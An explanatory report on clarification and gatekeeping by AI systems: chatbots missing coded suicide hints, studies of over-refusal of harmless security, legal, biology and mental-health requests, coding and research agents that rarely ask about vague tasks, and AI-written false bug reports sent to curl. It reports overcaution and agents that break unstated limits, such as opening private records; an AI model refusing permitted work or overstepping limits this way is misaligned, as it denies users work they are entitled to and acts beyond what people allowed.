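Real conversations contain hints that a test designer would be unlikely to invent. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's separate safety classifier missed the risk, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

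Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. The classifier may have missed more cases, because clinicians read only conversations that an AI judge had flagged, and the vaguest hints were the least likely to be flagged often enough. One flag in four runs was enough for the first 10,000 conversations, but a conversation in the second 10,000 needed at least three.

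### The costs of a low threshold

A chatbot should need much less evidence of risk to ask a question than to call the police. If missing a person at risk is 100 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the chatbot should ask whenever the probability of risk is above about 1%. If calling the police on someone who is not in danger is half as bad as missing someone who is, it should call only when the probability is above about 33%. These ratios are invented, but almost any plausible ones would justify asking at a much lower probability than alerting anyone.

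An unnecessary question can be a minor mistake. In one *SAFE-Teen* conversation, a 14-year-old asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether it cared about them and mentioned "other stuff". The chatbot asked what was going on and told them to contact a crisis line if they might hurt themselves. The teenager said they wouldn't hurt themselves and kept talking.

Repeated referrals can do more damage. Another simulated teenager, who had nightmares about an abusive aunt, told Claude Sonnet 5.5 that its suggestions of outside help felt like being sent away. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that unnecessary urgency may weaken people's trust in a chatbot's advice. Caution can also block harmless requests. Ash directly answered only about 5% of RAND's very-low-risk questions.

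Alerting other people carries the greatest risk. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital, and that a police response can be dangerous for minority groups. Mock and colleagues cite research that found adolescents often fear a professional will tell their parents. If users expect a chatbot to alert others, some will hide what they feel, and the system will miss them without anyone knowing.

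Predicting who will attempt suicide is also very hard. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Many of the others need help too, but a rate this low is a weak basis for sending the police to everyone at high risk. A chatbot should ask about suicide early, even if the user has only hinted at it, and alert someone only when the danger is clear and immediate. It should also tell users beforehand when it would do so.

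### What developers have changed

In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* that chatbots had become significantly better at responding to suicidal thoughts. In longer conversations, though, "breadcrumbs were missed".

By February 2026, Claude had a classifier that displayed a crisis banner, and ChatGPT offered hotline details and calming exercises. Gemini could respond to a high-risk message with crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was not referring these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

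Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses.

Their tests in September 2026 suggest that developers have largely fixed how chatbots first reply to a plain statement of suicide risk. But after the user refused outside help, the newer version of each of the five chatbots they could compare stopped recommending it sooner than the version it replaced. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two model lines. The newer models may respect users' wishes more, but the chatbots that stopped soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support.

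Current models still have trouble with hints of suicide risk, and some do much worse than others. On the *SAFE-Teen* criteria for acute harm, which include indirect suicide risk, failure rates without the teen-aware prompt ranged from 15.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 56.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

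## Refused requests and users' explanations of purpose

A chatbot that overlooks a hint of suicide risk reads too little into what a user writes. Chatbots also read too much into messages and treat innocent requests as dangerous. Users then have to show that they mean no harm, often without knowing what looked suspicious.

*Over-refusal* is a model's refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example "How to kill a python process" in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. A programmer would read this as a question about how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language, but the words "how to kill a python" look violent on their own.

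### How refusal training spills over

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Training on one request also changes how the model responds to others. If x is a request in the training data, y the response to it and x′ some other request, then roughly

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where ΔP is the change in the probability of giving response y to x′, and K measures how similarly the two requests affect the model's parameters. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and stayed high throughout training. Each lesson in refusing a harmful request was therefore also a weaker lesson in refusing the look-alike. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger ones learned to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless look-alikes also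 rose above 20%.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model answers harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained copies of the same models on different versions of the refusals. When the refusals opened with a stock phrase like "I can't help with that" and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in one test. It answered 71% when the stock phrase was removed and 80% when the reasons named the specific act. The share of harmful requests it answered rose slightly, from 2% to between 2% and 6%, depending on the version and the test. Models apparently learn less from a refusal that doesn't specify what was wrong.

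Commercial models vary widely in how often they refuse requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology research prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Only a third of the prompts were about plainly benign targets, so some of the refusals may have been justified. Still, how much a biologist has to explain depends heavily on which company's model she uses.

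### The same words from different people

Better training can fix the Python example, because the wording shows that the request is harmless, but it cannot enable an AI to distinguish between two users who type the same sentence for different reasons.

AI models often refuse legitimate requests in computer security, where defenders have to study attackers' methods. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack, but none about reading logs.

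Someone in the room could see which team a student was on, but a model usually receives only text, and anyone can type that they are a defender, a doctor or a lawyer. A false explanation may read exactly like a true one, so the model can treat a stated purpose only as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on who tends to give that explanation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every 1,000 people who send a certain request mean harm. Half of the 990 honest people explain their purpose. Nine of the ten who mean harm also do, because they expect suspicion. Of the 504 people who explain, nine mean harm, which is 1.8%, compared with 1% of everyone who sends the request. An explanation therefore makes harmful intent slightly more likely, even though 98% of the explanations are true. If honest people explained more often than those who mean harm, an explanation would make harmful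 intent less likely.

### When a true explanation backfires

There is some evidence that explaining a request makes a model more likely to refuse it. In the security competition, models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation or their team's role, and 11.6% of the others. This comparison was observational, and students may have explained themselves more when their requests sounded risky. The automated method for spotting refusals also overcounted them. In a sample, it flagged 50% of responses as refusals, while human reviewers flagged 35%.

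Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, avoided the first problem by sending the same prompts with and without an introduction. They chose four small models that a lawyer might run on her own computer to keep case files confidential. The 1,000 prompts touched on violence, sex, crime and similar topics but were all harmless. In one version, the user first said they were legal counsel for a national supreme court.

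In English, introductions of this kind clearly raised refusals in three of the four models. Adding up the published counts for French and German gives these totals:

| Model | French, no introduction | French, court introduction | German, no introduction | German, court introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 165 | 461 | 160 | 521 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62 | 125 | 40 | 74 |
| Apertus 8B | 14 | 250 | 19 | 31 |
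| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Kucherenko and colleagues describe the effect as much weaker in German, but the totals show that this is mainly true of Apertus. A French speaker who introduced herself to Apertus as a lawyer would have had a quarter of her harmless requests refused, while a German speaker who did the same would have had about 3% refused, and neither could have guessed this. The study counted refusals by keyword, so it may have missed indirect ones, and larger models may behave differently.

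Even irrelevant personal details can make an AI agent more likely to refuse a request. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents 176 harmless tasks, sometimes adding a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks without the biography, 38.1% with it, and 46.0% when the biography also mentioned a mental health condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4% under the same three conditions. The mental health sentence usually had a modest additional effect, which was not always statistically reliable. Refusing these harmless tasks protected nobody, though some developers may want their models to be more careful with vulnerable people.

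Evidence about other groups is thinner. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about abortion stigma as 627 invented people. It refused to answer as 42.6% of the very religious people and 7.8% of the somewhat religious. It also refused for 60.0% of those aged 15 to 18, compared with 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24, though in some of those refusals it cited the protection of minors. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. Letting people explain themselves can therefore disadvantage those who have to reveal more about themselves to do so.

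Explanations don't always backfire, though. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on seemingly harmless requests. The models often complied when the request came with a benign motive and refused in various ways when it came with a malicious one. These prompts stated what the user wanted the answer for, while the legal and security examples mostly stated who the user was. A purpose may be more convincing than a title because it has to fit the request, but finding out would require testing both on the same prompts.

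### Being misread in a conversation about mental health

The refusal itself harms some people. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

One user, talking with a chatbot about getting older, mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He had not asked for advice, and he began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot told her, "I can't break curses for you." She had not asked it to, and she found the reply insulting.

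Both wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before refusing. The man suggested that it could tell him what it thought he meant and ask whether that was right. He could have answered in one word, whereas after a refusal he had to work out what had gone wrong and argue against it.

The professionals had a different reason for wanting questions. A worrying request may not reveal the need behind it, so a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get. Questions can also uncover danger as well as rule it out. One professional described how clinicians assess suicide risk by asking about a plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts, growing more concerned with each answer.

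The professionals were also more comfortable with refusals than the users were. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, they rated the short- and long-term effects of refusals at 4.07 on average, compared with 3.64 for users. Many of the professionals thought sending someone to a human was safest when nobody could predict what the chatbot would write next. Six users are too few to show how common these experiences are, and the refusals in the survey came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Still, both groups wanted the chatbot to ask a question first, which would be easy to do.

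### What a refusal tells the user

A refusal can at least help the user work out what to add. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by their stated reason, using 3,200 responses that 16 models gave to harmful requests.

| Reason given | Share of refusals | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | The model considers the request harmful, wrong or illegal |
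| None | 23% | Only that the model will not help |
| Policy | 6% | A rule of the system forbids it |
| Capacity | 1% | The model lacks a tool, access, information or a human ability |

Capacity refusals are the most useful here, because a user who learns that the model cannot open a file can paste in the text. A policy refusal shows where the limit comes from, but not necessarily whether any explanation would change the answer. An ethical reason can be informative if it names the particular harm, since the user can then see the misunderstanding. A general principle is much less useful. If a chatbot told the programmer that violence is never acceptable, she might guess that "kill" was the problem, but a user whose request was misread in a less obvious way would not know what to clarify.

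The taxonomy has no category for a clarifying question, partly because the researchers used requests that a model should usually refuse, and there may have been nothing useful to ask. But Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that standard safety tests also tend to count a clarifying question as a refusal. A developer who trains a model to ask before refusing may therefore get no credit for it.

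### Changing the instructions does not supply the missing fact

A company that deploys a model can make it more lenient through its system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether such instructions help 13 models tell safe requests from unsafe ones, or only make them refuse more or less often. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Two standard measures separate the effects:

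d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

Instructions had a much larger and more consistent effect on c than on d′. On average, c was 0.553 when the prompt emphasised answering and 0.302 when it emphasised refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's averages, that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement. The results for the three leading commercial models are based on only 28 to 30 requests each.

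In the threshold formula, the instructions mostly changed the threshold and not the evidence about each user. Better evidence has to come from the user, from asking a question, or from someone who has checked who the user is.

### Who should carry the burden

If users have to explain their purpose each time, the developer has almost nothing to build, but every honest user has to do extra work, and the explanation may not help. A lawyer may also have to mention a client, or a patient an illness, and the system may then refuse more often.

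Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should take into account explanations it can't check. It should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. It may have to refuse a very dangerous task even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can help with a low-risk task even if most senders have bad intentions. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, and under it users shouldn't have to explain the purpose of a low-risk request such as stopping a Python process.

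When an AI gatekeeper asks the user for missing information, it takes on some of the work of specifying the request. The user may still answer falsely, but an honest user at least learns which fact matters. Asking questions has also measurably improved the work of coding agents given incomplete requests, though an agent working alone overnight may have nobody to ask.

With a partial safe answer, the user has to explain even less. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate responses to requests with benign or malicious motives. Giving general information without actionable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the user's motive made almost no difference to the ratings. The nine models tested rarely responded this way, perhaps because several of the systems that score answers during training ranked such responses low.

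However, these partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. People may have liked them partly because they did not notice. A nurse who mistakes half an answer for a whole one could be worse off than if the model had refused. Participants were also happiest with full answers, even when playing someone with bad intentions, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to what a model should reveal. A partial answer should state what it leaves out, even if people like it less.

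Of these approaches, only vetting people once verifies what they say instead of relying on it. It makes most sense where an explanation in the chat is unlikely to change the response. In the biology test, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models fell under the same safety-policy reason. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were giving a few standard refusals rather than reasoning case by case. A researcher cannot talk a model out of a standard refusal, but a company can give her access to a system with different safeguards.

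In November 2026, Anthropic began letting organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. It has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. An established security firm or a university laboratory can probably document its work. A self-employed security researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software may find that much harder, and a student would presumably need their college to apply. Vetting identifies users but doesn't establish the purpose of each later request, so an approved organisation still has to watch for stolen accounts and dishonest staff.

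A developer's approval is of little use to lawyers who must keep case files on their own computers if the approved model runs on the developer's servers. No organisation could vouch for the man who wanted to talk about drinking and getting older, so the chatbot would still have to ask him.

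## Incomplete bug reports given to coding agents

A question from the chatbot might have spared the man who mentioned his drink a needless refusal, but nobody measured how much it would have helped. This is easier to measure in software, where a project's automated tests show whether a fix works. A *bug report* tells a program's developers about something that does not work. A developer can now give it to a *coding agent*, an AI model that searches the program's files, edits them and runs the result. The agent is the gatekeeper because it either asks for missing details or starts work without them.

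People who report bugs struggled to supply the right details long before coding agents existed. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed developers and users of Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, three free-software projects, and received 466 responses. Most developers wanted the steps that trigger the bug, a *stack trace* (the list of functions that were running when the program failed) and a *test case* (a short piece of code that fails because of the bug). Users found these details the hardest to provide.

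O'Reilly's *Evidence for an Information Mismatch*, a book chapter on the survey, compares how often developers used each kind of detail with how often reporters provided it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.321, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Stack traces and test cases were among the biggest mismatches. Before AI tools could write detailed reports of bugs that don't exist, one developer complained that missing details caused more delay than incorrect ones, according to O'Reilly's *Problems with Bug Reports*.

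According to the project's page at Saarland University, the researchers also built a prototype called Cuezilla that rated new bug reports and recommended what to add. The reporter still had to find the stack trace, whereas a coding agent can sometimes trigger the crash and get the trace itself.

### A vague report and its complete version

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) includes a real report about Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, next to a vaguer version that an AI model wrote. When a user adds a structured array (one whose entries have several named fields) to an Astropy table, the library wraps it in a special class. The reporter thinks the wrapping is no longer necessary.

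| Detail | Complete report | Vague version | Could an agent find it in the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A `Table` turns the array into an `NdarrayMixin` | "The tabular container" wraps the array in a mixin | Yes, by searching the code |
| Desired result | The array becomes an ordinary `Column` | Open questions about whether to keep the wrapping | Only by guessing |
| Timing | Warn users now, make the change in version 5.2 | Not mentioned | The current version, but not the plan |
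| Background | Link to an earlier change | Not mentioned | Perhaps, in the project's history |

The vague version leaves out the class names, but that does little harm, because a competent agent can search for the place where tables wrap arrays. Leaving out the desired result is worse, because the report now has questions about whether anyone still needs the wrapping and how much notice users should get, and so reads more like an invitation to a discussion than a request for a change. The developers' fix removed the wrapping. An agent might guess that from the title, which still suggests removing it, but it might instead only add a warning.

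### The same reports with and without the details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was the first clear measurement of the harm such omissions do. It used 500 real reports from 12 Python projects that human annotators had judged clear enough to work from. GPT-4o, an AI model, shortened each report to describe the general problem without the important details. Coding agents then worked from the complete report, the short one, or the short one with a chance to ask questions. GPT-4o also answered these questions in the reporter's place, using the complete report and a list of the files that needed changing.

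The six models they tested are old now. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, came out in May 2025.

Every model fixed more bugs when it could ask questions than when it had only the short report, and it fixed the most with the complete report. Asking questions raised success by up to 74% over the short report alone. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 3.5 fixed 26.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete reports, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

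These models asked because their instructions required it. Without that instruction, they almost never did, even when most of the report was missing. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each model a random mix of complete and short reports and told it that it could ask. They used a mild instruction to ask if anything was unclear and a strong one stating that success depended on having all the details.

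| Model | Short reports with no question (mild) | Complete reports with a needless question (mild) | Short reports with no question (strong) | Complete reports with a needless question (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The strong instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything, which is no better than asking at random. It made the model quicker to ask but no better at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, much as system prompts mostly changed how often chatbots refused requests. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts, so it could evidently notice what was missing but didn't always act on it. Qwen 3 Coder was good at fixing bugs but never asked a question.

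The short reports were probably vaguer than most real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that annotators had marked as unclear, and found that the real ones contained more error messages, code and other concrete details. Still, some real reports contain just as little detail. In one, someone asked the SymPy project for "ASCII printing for Singularity Functions" and gave no example of what the output should look like.

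### Which questions are worth asking

One short bug report in *Ambig-SWE* described a method that failed on a certain kind of input in Python 3, but didn't name the method. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method it was, and the simulated reporter answered "Header.fromstring". In another case, Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where in the project a particular class was, which was less useful because a search of the code would have found the class.

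Newer models gained less from questions about where to look. DeepSeek-v2 fixed 13% of bugs when it had asked which files to change and 5% when it had not, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that better agents need less help finding the relevant files. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six when it was required to ask, and sometimes searched for files after being told where they were.

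*Asking What Matters* examines which missing details most reduce a coding agent's success. The researchers removed different combinations of details from real reports, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 cases. They then fitted statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information left in each report. They measured each kind's contribution by its *Shapley value*, which is the average change in the prediction from adding that kind, taken across the possible combinations of the others.

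Information about the error, such as a message or a description of the wrong output, had the largest value (0.183). Details of how to make the fix came next among the values given in the text (0.098), ahead of the expected behaviour (0.057). This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap, but it is consistent with developers' requests for stack traces in 2008.

The researchers also trained a small model to ask questions, rewarding it for those about the details that mattered most and that a reporter could supply. They compared it with GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano on 250 vague reports. The same coding agent wrote the fixes each time, so only the questions differed.

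| What the coding agent received | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vague report only | 22.4% | 0 |
| Answers to GPT-5 nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to the trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

GPT-5's questions recovered 13.2 of the 19.2 percentage points lost to the vague reports, about two thirds. The trained model scored slightly higher, by three bugs out of 250, so the two were about equally good. But the trained model asked 41% fewer questions, which matters a lot to the person answering them.

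Only about 37% of either model's questions could be answered from the complete report, so GPT-5 got roughly two useful answers per report and the trained model roughly one. Requests for the stack trace or Python version could usually be answered, but questions about a program's internal workings often could not, because the reporter could not see them.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work by cluttering its instructions. A version they trained without the reward for answerable questions fixed only 24.4% of the bugs. But that is still slightly more than with no questions, and GPT-5 nano fixed 29.6% with almost the same share of answerable questions. There is much better evidence that unanswerable questions waste a reporter's time than that they make the fix worse.

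Even an answerable question may be pointless. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about them but would not help with the choice. Asking when they need to arrive could settle it. The value of a question is

g = Q − V,

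where Q is the expected result if the agent asks and V is the expected result if it carries on without asking. The researchers estimated g by running an agent both ways from the same point, and used the results to train it. An agent that ignores the answer gains nothing, so the same question can be worth asking for one model and useless for another.

### Missing goals and missing limits

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model was tested in four *harnesses*, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. Only seven of the 48 tasks were mainly software repairs, and the others included work such as writing sales reports, so the results concern incomplete instructions in general.

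Each task came in a complete version and six incomplete ones. The incomplete versions obscured the goal (the result the user wanted), the context (such as which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). An *ambiguous* request allowed several reasonable readings, while a request with *missing* information left out something essential. One complete request, for example, was to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version was to provide "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gave only the file's location.

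A run counted as a success if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed every constraint, including any the request left out. With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time.

| What was unclear | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain from answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
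| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

The gains are estimates because nobody answered the agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked, Huang and colleagues replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. By this estimate, clarification would raise success by an average of 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear. It would help much less with constraints. Agents did 33.7 points worse when constraints were missing than when they were ambiguous, and this substitution reduced the gap only to 33.6 points.

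Asking about constraints can still help. In the few runs where agents asked when constraints were missing, complete information would have raised success from zero to about 65%. The overall gain is small because agents asked in only one run in twenty. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but it can finish a job without noticing that it hasn't been told about a prohibition. Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke a rule every time.

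The zero is partly due to the test's design, though. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request included a ban on opening certain private records. The version with missing constraints left out the ban and the privacy warnings in the tool descriptions, and it included an instruction to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the records was following its instructions, and many human assistants would have done the same.

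People who report bugs leave out constraints, often because they seem obvious. Someone who wants a crash fixed may not think to add that the program must still open their old files. A good agent would check whether changing the file format would make those files unreadable and, if so, ask before making the change.

How often an agent asks questions also depends heavily on its harness. When bug reports were incomplete, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. A company could therefore make its agent ask more often by changing its harness, without waiting for a better model, although more questions would help only if they were good.

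### Will better models remove the burden?

People can reasonably hope to write shorter reports as models improve, because a better agent can find the right file, reproduce the crash and work out what the developers probably intended. Qwen 3 Coder once had to fix how a program read two-digit years, and the short report did not state the rule. The model guessed it correctly from its knowledge of internet standards, though it may also have seen the fix during training.

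A guess like this works when the reporter wants what most people would want. But if a report has two equally likely meanings and nothing in the code favours either, even a perfect programmer will be wrong half the time without asking. Let s be an agent's chance of success when it understands the request, and let q be its chance of guessing the meaning correctly. If a wrong guess always fails, then

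success with a vague request = s × q,

and the loss from vagueness is s × (1 − q). Making the agent more skilled without making it a better guesser raises s and leaves q alone. It succeeds more often overall, but it also loses more percentage points to vagueness.

There is some evidence of this pattern in research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began by studying how three junior researchers revised their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final question included information missing from the first: limits such as a time or place in 45% of these cases, precise technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

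The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests. The scores below come from one of those tests, ResearchQA. They range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the answer met the needs expressed in the original question.

| Agent | Complete question | Limits removed | Technical terms made vague | All three kinds removed or made vague | Relative loss in the vaguest version |
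|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 | 60% |
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 | 65% |

Omitting or blurring a single detail lowered many scores. In the vaguest version, the two agents that did best on complete questions lost about 0.50 points each, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. The relative losses were similar, which is what the formula gives if the agents were about equally good at guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that stronger research agents generally lose more points.

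This is weak evidence about better models in general, because only three agents were tested, and the two "stronger" ones were small models trained specifically for research, while GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model. On another of the tests, ScholarQA-Bench, the highest-scoring agent instead lost the least. *AM-Bench* also gives some reason for caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth out of five, on average, on incomplete ones.

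The harm from a vague question may also be harder to notice in the answer than in the score. The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not reliably fall when questions became vaguer. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who knew little about the subject might not realise that a well-sourced report answered a different question.

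The agents rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 asked on 13% to 18% of the vaguest questions, depending on the test, and the other two agents on 2% at most. Agents sometimes stated an assumption and carried on, which gives the user something to correct. Those answers usually lost more than answers in which the agent had noticed nothing, probably because agents stated assumptions on the harder cases.

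Better models should therefore remove much of the work of finding things in the code, and they will probably guess ordinary intentions correctly more often. But they will still need facts that only the reporter has and choices that only the reporter can make, so they have to get better at noticing when those are missing.

### Asking a real reporter

The measured gains from asking questions all depend on someone answering. In *Ambig-SWE* and *Asking What Matters*, an AI model with the complete report answered immediately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be more cooperative than real users. A person who reports a crash may switch to another program within days and not answer.

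If only half of reporters answered, and the agent otherwise worked from the vague report, GPT-5's questions would raise success from 22.4% to about 29%, a gain of about 6.6 points instead of 13.2. The questions would still be worthwhile. In the invented example of a thousand harmed people, anyone who ignored the extra question got no help, so the question could do more harm than good. A coding agent can avoid leaving these people without help by starting work on its best guess and changing course if an answer arrives. It should wait only before doing something that is hard to undo, such as deleting data.

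Simulated reporters may also know more than real ones. Their answers came from complete reports, so someone had already found the error message or written the example. The users in the 2008 survey found those things difficult. *Asking What Matters* counts a request to share the stack trace as answerable, but a person who has never heard of a stack trace can't answer it without help. The agent could explain where to find one, or ask what the person clicked just before the crash and try to reproduce the crash itself.

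The best time to ask is while the reporter is still there, as Cuezilla did. An agent that searches the code first will ask better questions, but if the search takes an hour, the reporter may have gone. The agent could first ask what the reporter saw and what they expected, since neither is likely to be in the code, and save technical questions until after the search.

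## Detailed but false bug reports written with AI

Incomplete bug reports are an old problem for people who maintain free software. Since about 2024, maintainers have also received long, well-organised reports of bugs that do not exist. Many are about a supposed *vulnerability*, a flaw an attacker could exploit, so maintainers can't safely ignore them.

Detail used to be good evidence that a report was true. Someone who included exact steps and debugger output had usually spent hours with the program, and few people would put that much work into a false claim. Clear writing and good structure therefore helped reviewers sort reports, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), but AI has weakened that signal.

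Suppose, with invented numbers, that one report in six is valid, and that 80% of valid reports and 20% of false ones are detailed. Detail then multiplies the odds of validity by four, from 1:5 to 4:5, so a detailed report has a 44% chance of being valid and a short one about 5%. If AI makes 95% of both kinds detailed, every report has a one in six chance of being valid, whatever its length or polish. A maintainer who still dismisses short reports out of habit then loses valid ones, and the remaining reports are no more likely to be valid. The same could happen wherever readers treat effort as a sign of sincerity, as with AI-assisted legal complaints.

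### The curl project

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded it and still leads it. From 2019, curl paid people who reported vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a company that runs such *bug bounty* programmes. Rewards ran from $500 to $10,000. By July 2025 the programme had found 81 real vulnerabilities for just over $90,000, as Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

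By then it was also attracting a lot of worthless reports. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 about a supposed flaw in how curl handled HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included a demonstration and debugger output, but the debugger session was fake and the function said to contain the flaw did not exist in curl. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

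About one in six reports to curl used to describe a real vulnerability. In the first half of 2025 the share was about 5%, and Stenberg classed about 20% of submissions as AI "slop". Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total, and some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. At 5%, the team had to review about 20 reports to find one vulnerability, or 30 to 240 hours of work, compared with 9 to 72 hours at the old rate.

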